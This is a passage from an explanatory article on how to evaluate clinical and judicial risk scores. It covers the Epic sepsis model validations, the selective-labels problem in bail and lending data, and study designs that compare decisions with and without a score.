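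Van Calster and colleagues fitted the recalibration to the same 894 women on whom they then tested it, so the O:E ratio had to be exactly 1. Finding out how well the recalibration works would require testing it on new patients.

A measure can meet both criteria without being one of the four they call essential. They include the AUC because it isolates ranking, the calibration plot because it shows where the probabilities are wrong and in which direction, and net benefit, or a similar measure, because it weighs good decisions against harmful ones. They consider the O:E ratio, ECE and Brier score acceptable but not essential. The O:E ratio covers only part of calibration, ECE hides the direction of the error, and the Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. They find overall measures like the Brier score more useful for comparing models on the same patients.

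### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model has had more outside testing than most hospital scores. Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, released the first version in 2018. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes so that staff can respond early to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

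Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. As described earlier, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. They also found that the model was poorly calibrated.

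Epic and the Michigan researchers used different reference standards. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis, and Singh points out that "clinicians miss sepsis". His team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and removed alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, since these are of little use.

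This is an instance of the shared error that worries supporters of the outcome standard. A model trained and tested on the sepsis that doctors recognized is scored as correct when it agrees with them, even about the patients they overlooked. Still, the drop to 0.63 doesn't measure that error alone, because the Michigan team changed both the definition and the timing. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own definition of sepsis, which he considered imprecise. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

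Later tests at other hospitals also fell short of Epic's figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the first sepsis model, covering more than 900,000 admissions. The pooled AUC was 0.65, and individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

Their review also covered other Epic tools. The model that predicts deterioration on the ward had an AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic had reported. A model for identifying patients near the end of life reached 0.76, compared with the 0.89 Epic had reported. Most of the 22 studies gave no calibration measures, which means much of the published evidence shows only how well the tools rank patients.

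In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies tested first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. The first point is fair, and the newer model has done better. But in August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the first sepsis model, so the poor results still mattered to their patients.

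### The second version

Epic released the second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. Each system had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. To compare the models, the researchers found the score at which each would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

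| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score that catches 60% | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The AUCs are much higher than those in the first Michigan study. The new model also outperformed the old one on the same patients in all four systems, so easier cases or a different definition of sepsis do not fully explain the improvement.

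The figures leave out some of the hardest patients. The model is unreliable during the first hour if a blood count isn't yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that situation. They made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Even this outcome record depends partly on clinicians' judgement, because the definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A case that nobody treated would not count.

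### Counting stays or predictions

All the AUCs in the table count each hospital stay once, although the model may produce hundreds of scores during a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), examines how much this choice matters. It uses data from 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where the second version was running without showing its scores to staff. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of those stays.

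The usual analysis used one score from each stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score from the eight hours before it began. For the others, it was the highest score from the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86.

They then evaluated the model repeatedly during each stay. Starting two hours after admission, they took the highest score from the previous two hours, checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, and calculated an AUC. They repeated this for every later hour and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The average AUC was 0.62.

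An invented example shows how the same scores can produce both results. One patient scores 10 every hour for seven hours and 40 in the eighth, then develops sepsis. A second patient stays well and scores 20 every hour. The model ranks the two correctly by their highest scores, 40 against 20, for an AUC of 1. It ranks them correctly in only one of the eight hours, for an average hourly AUC of 0.125. The first test rewards the model for a single late peak, but a nurse who compared the scores in any of the first seven hours would have seen a higher score for the patient who stayed well.

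The length of a stay also affects the comparison. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, long enough for about 19 scores, while a full eight-hour window before sepsis contains 32. Suppose each score had a random 2% chance of crossing the alert threshold. The model would flag 48% of patients with 32 scores but only 32% of those with 19, so it would appear to predict sepsis even though its scores were random. The real effect would be smaller, because successive scores are similar and many patients developed sepsis before eight hours had passed.

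Tuttle and colleagues add that the usual analysis ignores false alarms earlier in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. At a threshold of 25, the usual analysis gave about 6 false alerts for every true one, while the hour-by-hour analysis gave 24. When the researchers simulated a common hospital practice, muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms had silenced useful later alerts.

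Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions in their 2026 study, counting a prediction as correct if sepsis followed within four hours. The AUC fell at every site, but only by 0.03 to 0.07. The larger drop in Boston is probably due largely to averaging separate hourly AUCs. Each hourly AUC compares patients who have been in hospital for the same time, so it can't be raised by the fact that sepsis is most common soon after arrival. The share of alerts that were right fell sharply in the four systems as well, from 13–26% of flagged patients to 2–4% of flagged predictions.

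The right unit depends on the decision the score supports. A hospital that uses the model once per patient, to put people on a watchlist, can reasonably count stays. If a nurse goes to the bedside for each alert, the hospital needs to count alerts. A supplier that quotes an AUC of 0.86 without giving the unit has left out information the buyer needs.

### Why one validation isn't enough

A successful test in one hospital is weak evidence that a score will work in another. In the four-system study, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the first version of the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients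 with several illnesses.

Patel and colleagues found that at least 93% of the variation between results for each Epic tool reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. An average AUC therefore poorly predicts how a tool will perform at a particular hospital. They advise hospitals to run a tool silently on their own patients before using it, keep monitoring it afterwards, and consider retraining it on local data. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters to adapt the second sepsis model.

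A model's results for a whole hospital can obscure poor performance in a subgroup. In the Boston study, the AUC per stay was 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases. Sepsis was ten times as common in this group as among the youngest patients, so part of the overall AUC came from ranking older people above younger ones, which doesn't help a doctor on a geriatric ward. At the threshold of 25, the model gave false alerts in about a third of older patients' stays without sepsis and missed nearly two-thirds of the cases in patients under 34.

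Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what they would expect from how common sepsis was in each group. That may reassure a hospital that the score doesn't treat groups unequally, but a score that ranks older patients inaccurately is less useful for those patients, whatever the reason.

Validation also goes out of date. Patients, treatments and measurement methods change, and calibration can worsen even if the ranking doesn't. If the failure rate halved in every band of the 1,000-case example, the O:E ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.375, but the bands would still be in the right order. ADNEX's developers used patients from 1999 to 2012, and the validation study in which there were 23% more cancers than expected used patients from 2015 to 2019. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so time isn't necessarily the cause. Either way, the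 hospital needs to correct the probabilities.

Each new test needs enough failures to be informative. Early guidance cited by Van Calster and colleagues set a minimum of 100 to 200 events, and newer methods calculate the number for each model. At the Boston hospitals' sepsis rate of 3.3%, about 3,000 stays would produce 100 cases, so a large hospital could repeat the test several times a year. The hospital described earlier, with about five serious injuries a year from AI advice, would need 20 years to reach 100.

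## The view that past decisions distort both records

Even after 20 years, that hospital would have outcomes only for the advice its doctors had followed. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because a person's decision determines whether anyone sees them. Court registers and loan records are incomplete for the same reason. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the problem to testers collecting data under the same decision system they hope to improve.

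An outcome table therefore reflects the experts' decisions as well as the score. In the example of 1,000 cases, it covers only the 810 in which the experts accepted the recommendation.

| Stated chance of failure | Accepted | Failures recorded | Recorded failure rate | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (5%) | 570 | 25 | 4.4% | 5% |
| Medium (20%) | 210 | 15 | 7.1% | 15% |
| High (50%) | 30 | 4 | 13.3% | 30% |
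| All | 810 | 44 | 5.4% | 10.5% |

The 44 failures and 766 sound cases make 33,704 pairs. The score ranks the failure higher in 11,135 pairs and ties in 16,654. With each tie counted as half, the AUC is (11,135 + 8,327) / 33,704, or 0.58. The score's true AUC is 0.70, but it looks little better than guessing here because the experts' overrides removed 26 of the 30 failures in the high band and only 5 of the 30 in the low band.

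The record also makes the calibration error look larger than it is. The stated probabilities of the accepted cases add up to 85.5 expected failures, so the O:E ratio is 0.51 rather than the true 0.75. If the institution restated the high band at 13% to match its records, the figure shown to doctors would be less than half the real risk, and they might accept advice that they now override.

The score looks worse when experts are better at catching recommendations that would fail. If the experts had overridden exactly the 105 recommendations that would have failed, the record would contain no failures and nobody could compute an AUC. If they had stopped overriding, the AUC would have risen from 0.58 to 0.70 while failures rose from 44 to 105. A manager who watched only the AUC would think the score had improved.

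The override record has a similar defect, because a decision reflects what an expert wants as well as what she expects. Suppose two loan officers agree that an applicant has a 15% chance of default. One rejects anyone above 10% and the other rejects anyone above 20%, so only the first overrides the AI's approval. The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024) faced this difficulty when it studied bail decisions in New York City, because it couldn't observe a judge's preferences, such as leniency towards younger defendants, or everything the judge knew about a case.

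### Two different probabilities

A pretrial risk score should estimate P(Y=1 | X), the chance that a defendant with recorded facts X, such as the charge and past convictions, would miss court if released (Y=1). But De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained on court outcomes estimates P(Y=1 | X, D=1), the chance for defendants with those facts whom a judge chose to release (D=1) rather than detain (D=0).

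Suppose 100 defendants have the same charge and record. Relatives of 50 of them come to the courtroom, which the file doesn't mention. Of these 50 defendants, 10 would miss court if released, compared with 30 of the other 50. If the judge releases only the defendants whose relatives came, the register will show 10 misses among 50 people, or 20%. The rate for all 100 is 40%. The two probabilities are related as follows:

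P(Y=1 | X) = P(D=1 | X) × P(Y=1 | X, D=1) + P(D=0 | X) × P(Y=1 | X, D=0)

Here, that is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.40. The court's records contain every input except 0.60, the rate at which the detained defendants would have missed court if released.

A score trained on released defendants would predict that 20% miss court, and a calibration test on more released defendants would confirm that figure. If the court then released everyone with that charge and record, twice as many would miss court as the score had predicted.

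Experts often act on unrecorded facts. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a physician with a test result the model lacks and a social worker who has heard details over the phone.

### Reweighting on recorded facts

If the records include every fact that both influenced the experts and bears on the outcome, a tester can correct the outcome table by weighting the accepted cases, so that each represents itself and a share of the similar cases that experts rejected. Each accepted case gets a weight of 1 / P(D=1 | X), so if experts accepted a quarter of a group of similar cases, each accepted case in that group counts four times.

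Suppose 120 of the 300 medium-band recommendations are for patients who take a blood thinner, and 40 of these would fail. Experts override 90 of the 120, choosing them without regard to anything else that affects the risk. They accept the other 180 recommendations, 5 of which fail. If the 30 accepted blood-thinner cases are typical, they include 10 failures. Because experts accepted only one in four blood-thinner cases, each of these failures is counted four times, which gives 40. Adding the other 5 gives 45, the true number for the band.

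If the file doesn't mention the blood thinner, the tester can weight only by band. Each of the 210 accepted cases then counts as 300/210, or about 1.43, cases, and the estimate is 21 failures instead of 45. Doing this in all three bands raises the AUC only from 0.58 to 0.61. The weights correct for how few high-band cases the experts accepted, but not for their skill in accepting the safer ones.

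Reweighting also fails if experts reject every case of a certain kind, because there are no accepted cases to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this is common under selective labels, since the cases that experts find easiest to reject never have an observed outcome. In New Hampshire, for instance, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so weighting can't show whether they would have come to court if released.

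Their remedy is an early form of the expert-consistency method described above. They apply it where experts have less than a 5% chance of making the decision that would reveal the outcome, and reweight the remaining cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within two years, which the county tracked only if a call worker had sent the case for investigation.

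The labels taken from workers' decisions made almost no difference to measured performance, because workers predictably dismissed only a few kinds of referral. The method helped much more when the researchers altered the data so that these predictable dismissals were always correct. That result shows how much the method can help when experts are right, but it doesn't show whether the hotline's workers were right.

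### Comparing lenient and strict judges

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method called contraction, which avoids guessing how detained defendants would have behaved. It suits courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random and have some judges who release many more defendants than others.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 13 miss court. A tester removes the 20 defendants with the highest risk scores from the lenient judge's 90, as if the court had detained them. If 8 of those 20 had missed court, 10 misses remain among the other 70, compared with the strict judge's 13 at the same release rate.

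The test doesn't require outcomes for the 10 defendants whom the lenient judge detained, because they stay detained. It also accounts for unrecorded facts, since random assignment gives the two judges defendants who are similar in those respects too.

But contraction tests a combination of the score and the lenient judge. If she was good at choosing the 10 defendants to detain, her choices make the score look better. The method can't show what would happen if the court released more people than its most lenient judge does. It also estimates the failure rate only at a particular release rate, so it doesn't test calibration. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, add that contraction gives a single failure rate even though the data are consistent with a range.

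The best-known application is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail. It combined lenient judges' decisions with a machine-learning score and compared the results with those of stricter judges. In one policy simulation, using the score reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The study found that all categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and that a court could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

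These are the largest effects in a simulation, not results from a court that adopted the score. Larger cuts in jailing depend more on releasing people whom even lenient judges had detained, and nobody observed how those people would have behaved if released. Judges may also have goals that the score leaves out, such as preventing violent crime. Kleinberg and colleagues tried to account for both problems and still found potentially large gains.

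Later research on New York City tries to separate judges' mistakes from their preferences. The University of Chicago Crime Lab calls a prediction mistake systematic if a judge's decisions reflect a wrong estimate of how often defendants with certain recorded characteristics miss court, not a preference about whom to release. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that the economist Ashesh Rambachan analysed 758,027 decisions and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. The article also says this means algorithms would be 20% more accurate, but the figure is the share of judges who make such mistakes, not the share of decisions that are wrong.

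### Judges as an instrument

Random assignment can also help estimate the risk itself. Economists call the assigned judge an instrument because the judge affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to whether the defendant would miss court. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows what a tester can learn from such an instrument.

Methods that compare decision-makers require that the decision-makers differ in how they decide and that the assignment of cases is unrelated to unrecorded facts. The decision-maker must also affect the recorded outcome only through the decision. This condition may be harder to meet in a hospital than in a court, because a doctor who accepts the AI's choice of drug may also watch the patient more closely than a colleague would.

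For two judges whose defendants have the same recorded facts, their formula reduces to:

P(Y=1 | X) = (difference in misses per defendant received) / (difference in release rates)

For the two judges above, this gives (0.18 − 0.13) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.25. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, 25% of the 20 additional defendants she releases miss court. The formula assumes that this rate applies to all defendants. But if both judges release the safest defendants and detain the most dangerous, the additional 20 come from the middle. Their rate equals the overall rate only if the safest and most dangerous defendants, taken together, would also miss court at that rate. Chen, Li and Mao describe the conditions for an exact answer as overly strong.

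*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* starts from an imaginary judge who releases nearly everyone. If the court assigned her cases at random, the misconduct rate among the people she released would be close to the rate for all defendants. Since no such judge exists, the study extends the trend among real judges. In the example, 18.6% of the defendants released by the strict judge miss court, compared with 20% of those released by the lenient judge. A straight line through these two points gives 20.7% at a release rate of 100%.

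Monotonicity is the assumption that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would. The study does not make this assumption, which Rambachan and colleagues consider particularly unlikely to hold when the instrument is the assigned decision-maker. For example, one judge may be strict about drug charges and lenient about theft, while another is the opposite.

The estimates of 25% and 20.7% use the same records, so they differ only because of their assumptions. Without either assumption, the records give only a range. Between 18 and 28 of the lenient judge's 100 defendants would miss court if all were released, depending on how many of the 10 she detained would have done so. The strict judge's range is 13 to 43. Random assignment gives both judges the same underlying rate, apart from chance, so the rate must be between 18% and 28%. Chen, Li and Mao derive the tightest possible bounds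 of this kind for more complicated cases and use them to train models.

### Bounds when experts know more than the record

Many institutions have too few experts to use them as an instrument, or deliberately give the hardest cases to the most experienced. They can still consider how different the unseen cases would have to be. Rambachan and colleagues set limits on the gap between the failure rates of unseen and seen cases with the same recorded facts. The equation for the two probabilities can then be rewritten:

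true rate = rate among accepted cases + (share overridden × gap)

The table applies this to the 1,000 recommendations, first with no limit on the gap in failure rates between overridden and accepted cases, and then assuming that overridden cases would fail 0 to 30 percentage points more often.

| Stated risk | Rate among accepted cases | Range with no assumption | Range with a gap of 0 to 30 points | True rate |
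|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4% | 4.2–9.2% | 4.4–5.9% | 5% |
| 20% | 7.1% | 5–35% | 7.1–16.1% | 15% |
| 50% | 13.3% | 4–74% | 13.3–34.3% | 30% |

With no assumption about the gap, the top of each range equals the failure rate under Tempest-Walters's composite label, because that label counts every override as a prevented failure. The bottom is the failure rate if every override was a mistake. All three stated risks fall within these ranges, so the outcomes of accepted cases alone can't show that any of them is wrong. But if the gap is between 0 and 30 points, the stated risks of 20% and 50% must both be too high.

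The institution can't confirm the 30-point limit from its own data. The real gaps in the example are 12, 26 and 24 points. An institution that assumed a gap of at most 20 points would get a range of 7.1% to 13.1% for the medium band, which excludes the true 15%. Rambachan and colleagues show how to base the limits on other evidence, such as random assignment or whether rejected loan applicants defaulted on credit from elsewhere.

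A tester can also start with a conclusion and calculate the gap that would overturn it, which Rambachan and colleagues call the breakdown level. The stated 50% is too high unless at least 66% of the 70 overridden recommendations in that band would have failed, a gap of about 52 points. Doctors may find it easier to judge whether a 66% failure rate is believable than to estimate the gap.

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored unrecorded facts suggested that a benchmark credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how much applicants without repayment data would have to differ from the rest for this disparity to disappear. They also built new scores and found that changing the assumed size of this difference substantially changed which applicants counted as high risk.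 Some repayment data was missing because applicants turned down loans the bank had offered, so a tester who allowed only for what loan officers knew would overlook those applicants' reasons.

### Scores that select their own data

A lender may also automatically approve everyone who scores above a cutoff and later retrain the model on the resulting loans. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that one round of this retraining can move the model as far from the correct result as its settings allow, even if the population of applicants stays the same.

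The proof uses an extreme case in which everyone would repay. One applicant in ten has a certain feature, and the model can adjust only the weight it gives to that feature, which can be zero or positive. A positive weight raises the estimated chance of repayment for applicants with the feature and lowers it for everyone else. With data on all applicants, training would set the weight to zero, because any positive weight underestimates the chance of repayment for nine applicants in ten. But a lender that starts with a positive weight approves only applicants with the feature. All of them repay, so retraining on their data raises the weight to its maximum.

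A test on approved loans would not reveal the problem, because the model predicts that those borrowers will repay, and they do. The lender never finds out that the other 90% would have repaid too.

To limit this error, Valdrighi and colleagues use real repayments for approved applicants and a range of possible repayment rates for rejected ones. They then train the model to minimize a pessimistic estimate of its error within that range. They prove a limit on how far the result of each round of retraining can be from the result that complete data would give. The limit is tighter if the lender rejects fewer applicants or can justify narrower ranges. A range of 0% to 100% always contains the true rate but may give little protection. In their lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome available.

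### Auditing overridden cases

The methods above work with the outcomes that past decisions revealed, but an institution can also collect some of the missing ones. Chen, Li and Mao contrast their own work on fixed datasets with research in which decision-makers choose which outcomes to collect, balancing what they learn against the cost of collection.

The most direct method is a random audit. In the example, the institution would randomly sample the overrides in each band and find out whether the AI's recommendation would have failed.

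| Band | Overrides | Reviewed | Failures found | Overrides per reviewed case | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Medium | 90 | 18 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| High | 70 | 35 | 13 | 2 | 26 |
| All | 190 | 59 | 20 | – | 61 |

Adding these 61 failures to the 44 recorded ones gives the true total of 105. The institution can then calculate the true failure rate in each band and the AUC of 0.70. It doesn't need to know why the experts overrode the recommendations, because a random sample represents all the overrides in a band.

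A real sample would rarely match the truth exactly. In the low band, a random 6 of the 30 overrides would include none of the 5 failures about 30% of the time, and the institution would estimate that experts had prevented none. About a quarter of the time, the sample would include two or more, for an estimate of at least 10. Across all three bands, about 95% of such audits would estimate between 40 and 82 prevented failures, whereas without an audit the number could be anything from 0 to 190.

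Finding out what would have happened may be harder than drawing the sample. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish outcomes that depend on the decision from those that do not. If an expert rejects an AI's reading of a scan, a later biopsy may show which of them was right, whatever treatment the patient received. A bank could approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom its staff would have rejected and treat any losses as the cost of the audit, but a hospital can't ethically give patients treatment that its doctors consider dangerous just to collect outcome data.

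If nobody can observe the true result, the institution may ask a panel of experts to judge the sampled overrides, which makes expert judgement the standard again. Suppose the panel recognizes every true failure but also wrongly counts 4 of the 12 sound recommendations in the medium-band sample as failures. It would report 10 failures instead of 6, and the estimate for the band's overrides would rise from 30 to 50. Adding the 15 recorded failures would put the band's apparent failure rate at 22% instead of 15%, so its stated risk of 20% would look slightly too low when it is actually too high. Reviewing more overrides would reduce the random error but not the panel's bias.

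## The view that decisions should be tested instead of scores

To find out whether a score is worth having, an institution can compare the decisions its experts make with and without it. It doesn't have to reconstruct every counterfactual outcome. A score can do good only by changing those decisions. If the experts in the example of 1,000 cases would have overridden the same 190 recommendations without ever seeing the score, it would have prevented no harm, even though its AUC would still be 0.70.

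Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which researchers gave a randomly chosen group of caseworkers a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so better recommendations would have made little difference. Liu and colleagues argue that institutions should evaluate a score like any other policy change, by its effect on decisions and outcomes. They add that many agencies would use simple priority rules if they had no score, so the score also has to be better than those rules.

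### Net benefit

Net benefit is a way to estimate the value of acting on a score without running an experiment. It assumes that people act on every case at or above a threshold t:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of cases. A true positive is a flagged case that would fail, and a false positive is one that would not.

The last term converts false alarms into the same unit as failures caught. A doctor who will act at a 20% risk but no lower accepts four needless interventions for each failure she catches, so each false alarm counts a quarter as much as a failure caught (0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25).

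In the example, acting on a flag means rejecting the AI's recommendation. Rejecting every recommendation with a stated risk of 20% or more would stop 75 failures and discard 325 sound recommendations. The net benefit is 0.075 − 0.325 × 0.25 = −0.006. Rejecting nothing has a net benefit of zero, so the institution would do better to ignore the score.

The medium band causes the loss because its true failure rate of 15% is below the threshold. Once recalibration corrects that band's predicted failure rate to 15%, the same rule flags only the high band, and the net benefit is 0.030 − 0.070 × 0.25 = +0.0125. This is equivalent to stopping 12.5 failures per 1,000 recommendations with no false alarms.

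A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares the score with acting on every case or on none. Here are three points from the curves for the example:

| Threshold | Reject everything | Original score | Recalibrated score | Reject nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.006 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.119 | −0.006 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.492 | −0.017 | 0 | 0 |

The range matters because experts disagree about how to weigh the two kinds of error. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40% for ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model. A surgeon who uses 5% accepts up to 19 needless advanced operations for each cancer treated, compared with up to 1.5 at 40%.

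Net benefit can also show how much a model with a high AUC improves decisions. At the usual 10% threshold, following ADNEX, which had an AUC of 0.91, instead of giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have spared 296 women with benign tumours and missed 20 cancers. At that threshold, nine needless operations count as much as one missed cancer, so avoiding 296 operations offsets about 33 missed cancers. Subtracting the 20 cancers missed leaves a net gain equivalent to detecting 13 cancers.

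The calculation still requires the true outcomes, and it assumes that people follow the threshold, but the experts in the example did not. They stopped 61 failures and rejected 129 sound recommendations. Their net benefit at the 20% threshold was 0.029, more than twice what the recalibrated score would achieve alone. Net benefit can't show whether they would have done equally well without seeing the score.

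### Silent running and before-and-after comparisons

The weakest design is silent running, in which an institution computes the score but hides it from staff, as the Boston hospitals did with the second sepsis model. This shows how well a score predicts when nobody reacts to it, but not whether it improves decisions.

Silent alerts, which the software creates but doesn't send, are more useful as a comparison group. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients in four units of a New York hospital. Staff received alerts about one group of patients, while alerts about the other group were silent. Researchers could therefore identify the patients in both groups whom the model flagged as at risk. But they didn't assign the groups at random, so differences in patients or staffing could also have affected the results.

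A before-and-after comparison measures outcomes when staff do see the score, but the comparison group comes from an earlier period. In 2026 Thomas Nahass and colleagues published such a study in the journal *NEJM AI*, covering 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey. The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. When a patient reached the highest risk category, an automatic alert went to a rapid-response team.

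According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the alerts began. Teams responded during 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

The odds of dying fell by 24% based on the raw death rates, and by 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' recorded risk. Some of the raw improvement therefore came from differences between the earlier and later patients, and adjustment can't account for differences that the records don't capture.

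The design can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of other changes made in the same period, either. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* reports that the hospitals also introduced a sepsis alert and began reviewing deaths to learn from them. The researchers attribute the benefit to a combination of staff training, greater awareness and alerts.

A change in who counts as high-risk could also lower the death rate among high-risk patients. Suppose 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients die. If nurses then record vital signs more often, another 300 patients with a 4% risk of death might also count as high-risk. About 12 of them would die, so the death rate would fall from 23.1% to 18.7% (243 of 1,300) even though no lives were saved. Adjustment would remove this effect only if it fully captured how much healthier the extra patients were.

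*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* studied the same index in four units of one hospital using a different design, regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. These patients should be very similar, and they are in hospital during the same period, so general improvements in care affect both groups. However, the result applies only to patients near the threshold, not to the sickest ones.

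### Staggered and randomised introduction

If hospitals start using a score on different dates, researchers can compare those that have started with those still waiting in the same month, so a mild flu season would help both groups. This works best when researchers choose the order at random, because hospitals that volunteer first may be improving anyway. RWJBarnabas introduced its alerts in stages, starting with one hospital in May 2023 and adding three more later that year, Becker's Hospital Review reports. But RWJBarnabas used these stages to refine the tool, so the earlier and later hospitals did not receive quite the same intervention.

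Randomising who gets the score is the strongest design. In hospitals, researchers often randomise whole units, because nurses who see alerts for some patients may start to treat the others differently. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial, with 74 units and about 60,000 admissions, of a warning system that uses machine learning to analyse notes and other records as nurses enter them. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. This is much stronger evidence that such warnings can save lives than a before-and-after comparison would be, although the trial tested a different score from the Epic index.

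### Human alone, AI alone and human with AI

Courts can randomise whether a judge sees the score at each hearing. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how this design gets around selective labels. They define a correct decision by what the defendant would do if released without bail. A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court, which the court records, or by imposing bail on someone who would have come anyway, which the court can't observe.

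Suppose a judge hears 200 cases, and a random draw decides which 100 include the score. Without the score, she releases 70 defendants, of whom 56 come to court and 14 don't. With it, she releases 75, of whom 60 come and 15 don't. Because the draw was random, the number n who would come if everyone were released should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. The judge therefore imposes bail needlessly on n − 56 defendants without the score and on n − 60 with it.

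The score therefore prevented four needless bail decisions and added one missed hearing, a net reduction of three mistakes, whatever the value of n. But if a court considers a missed hearing four times as bad as needless bail, as a 20% threshold implies, the gains and losses cancel out.

The method requires the score to affect defendants only through the judge's decision. For example, a defendant might behave differently if the judge told him he had a high score, even if the decision stayed the same.

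Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this approach to their own experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In randomly selected cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and roughly eight facts about criminal history to rate the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turned these ratings into a recommendation.

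| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see PSA | Judge saw PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

Seeing the recommendation reduced the judge's disagreement with it from 30.1% to 24.5% of cases. But the judge imposed cash bail about equally often, in 25.2% of cases without the PSA and 25.6% with it, and the rate of mistaken decisions did not change significantly.

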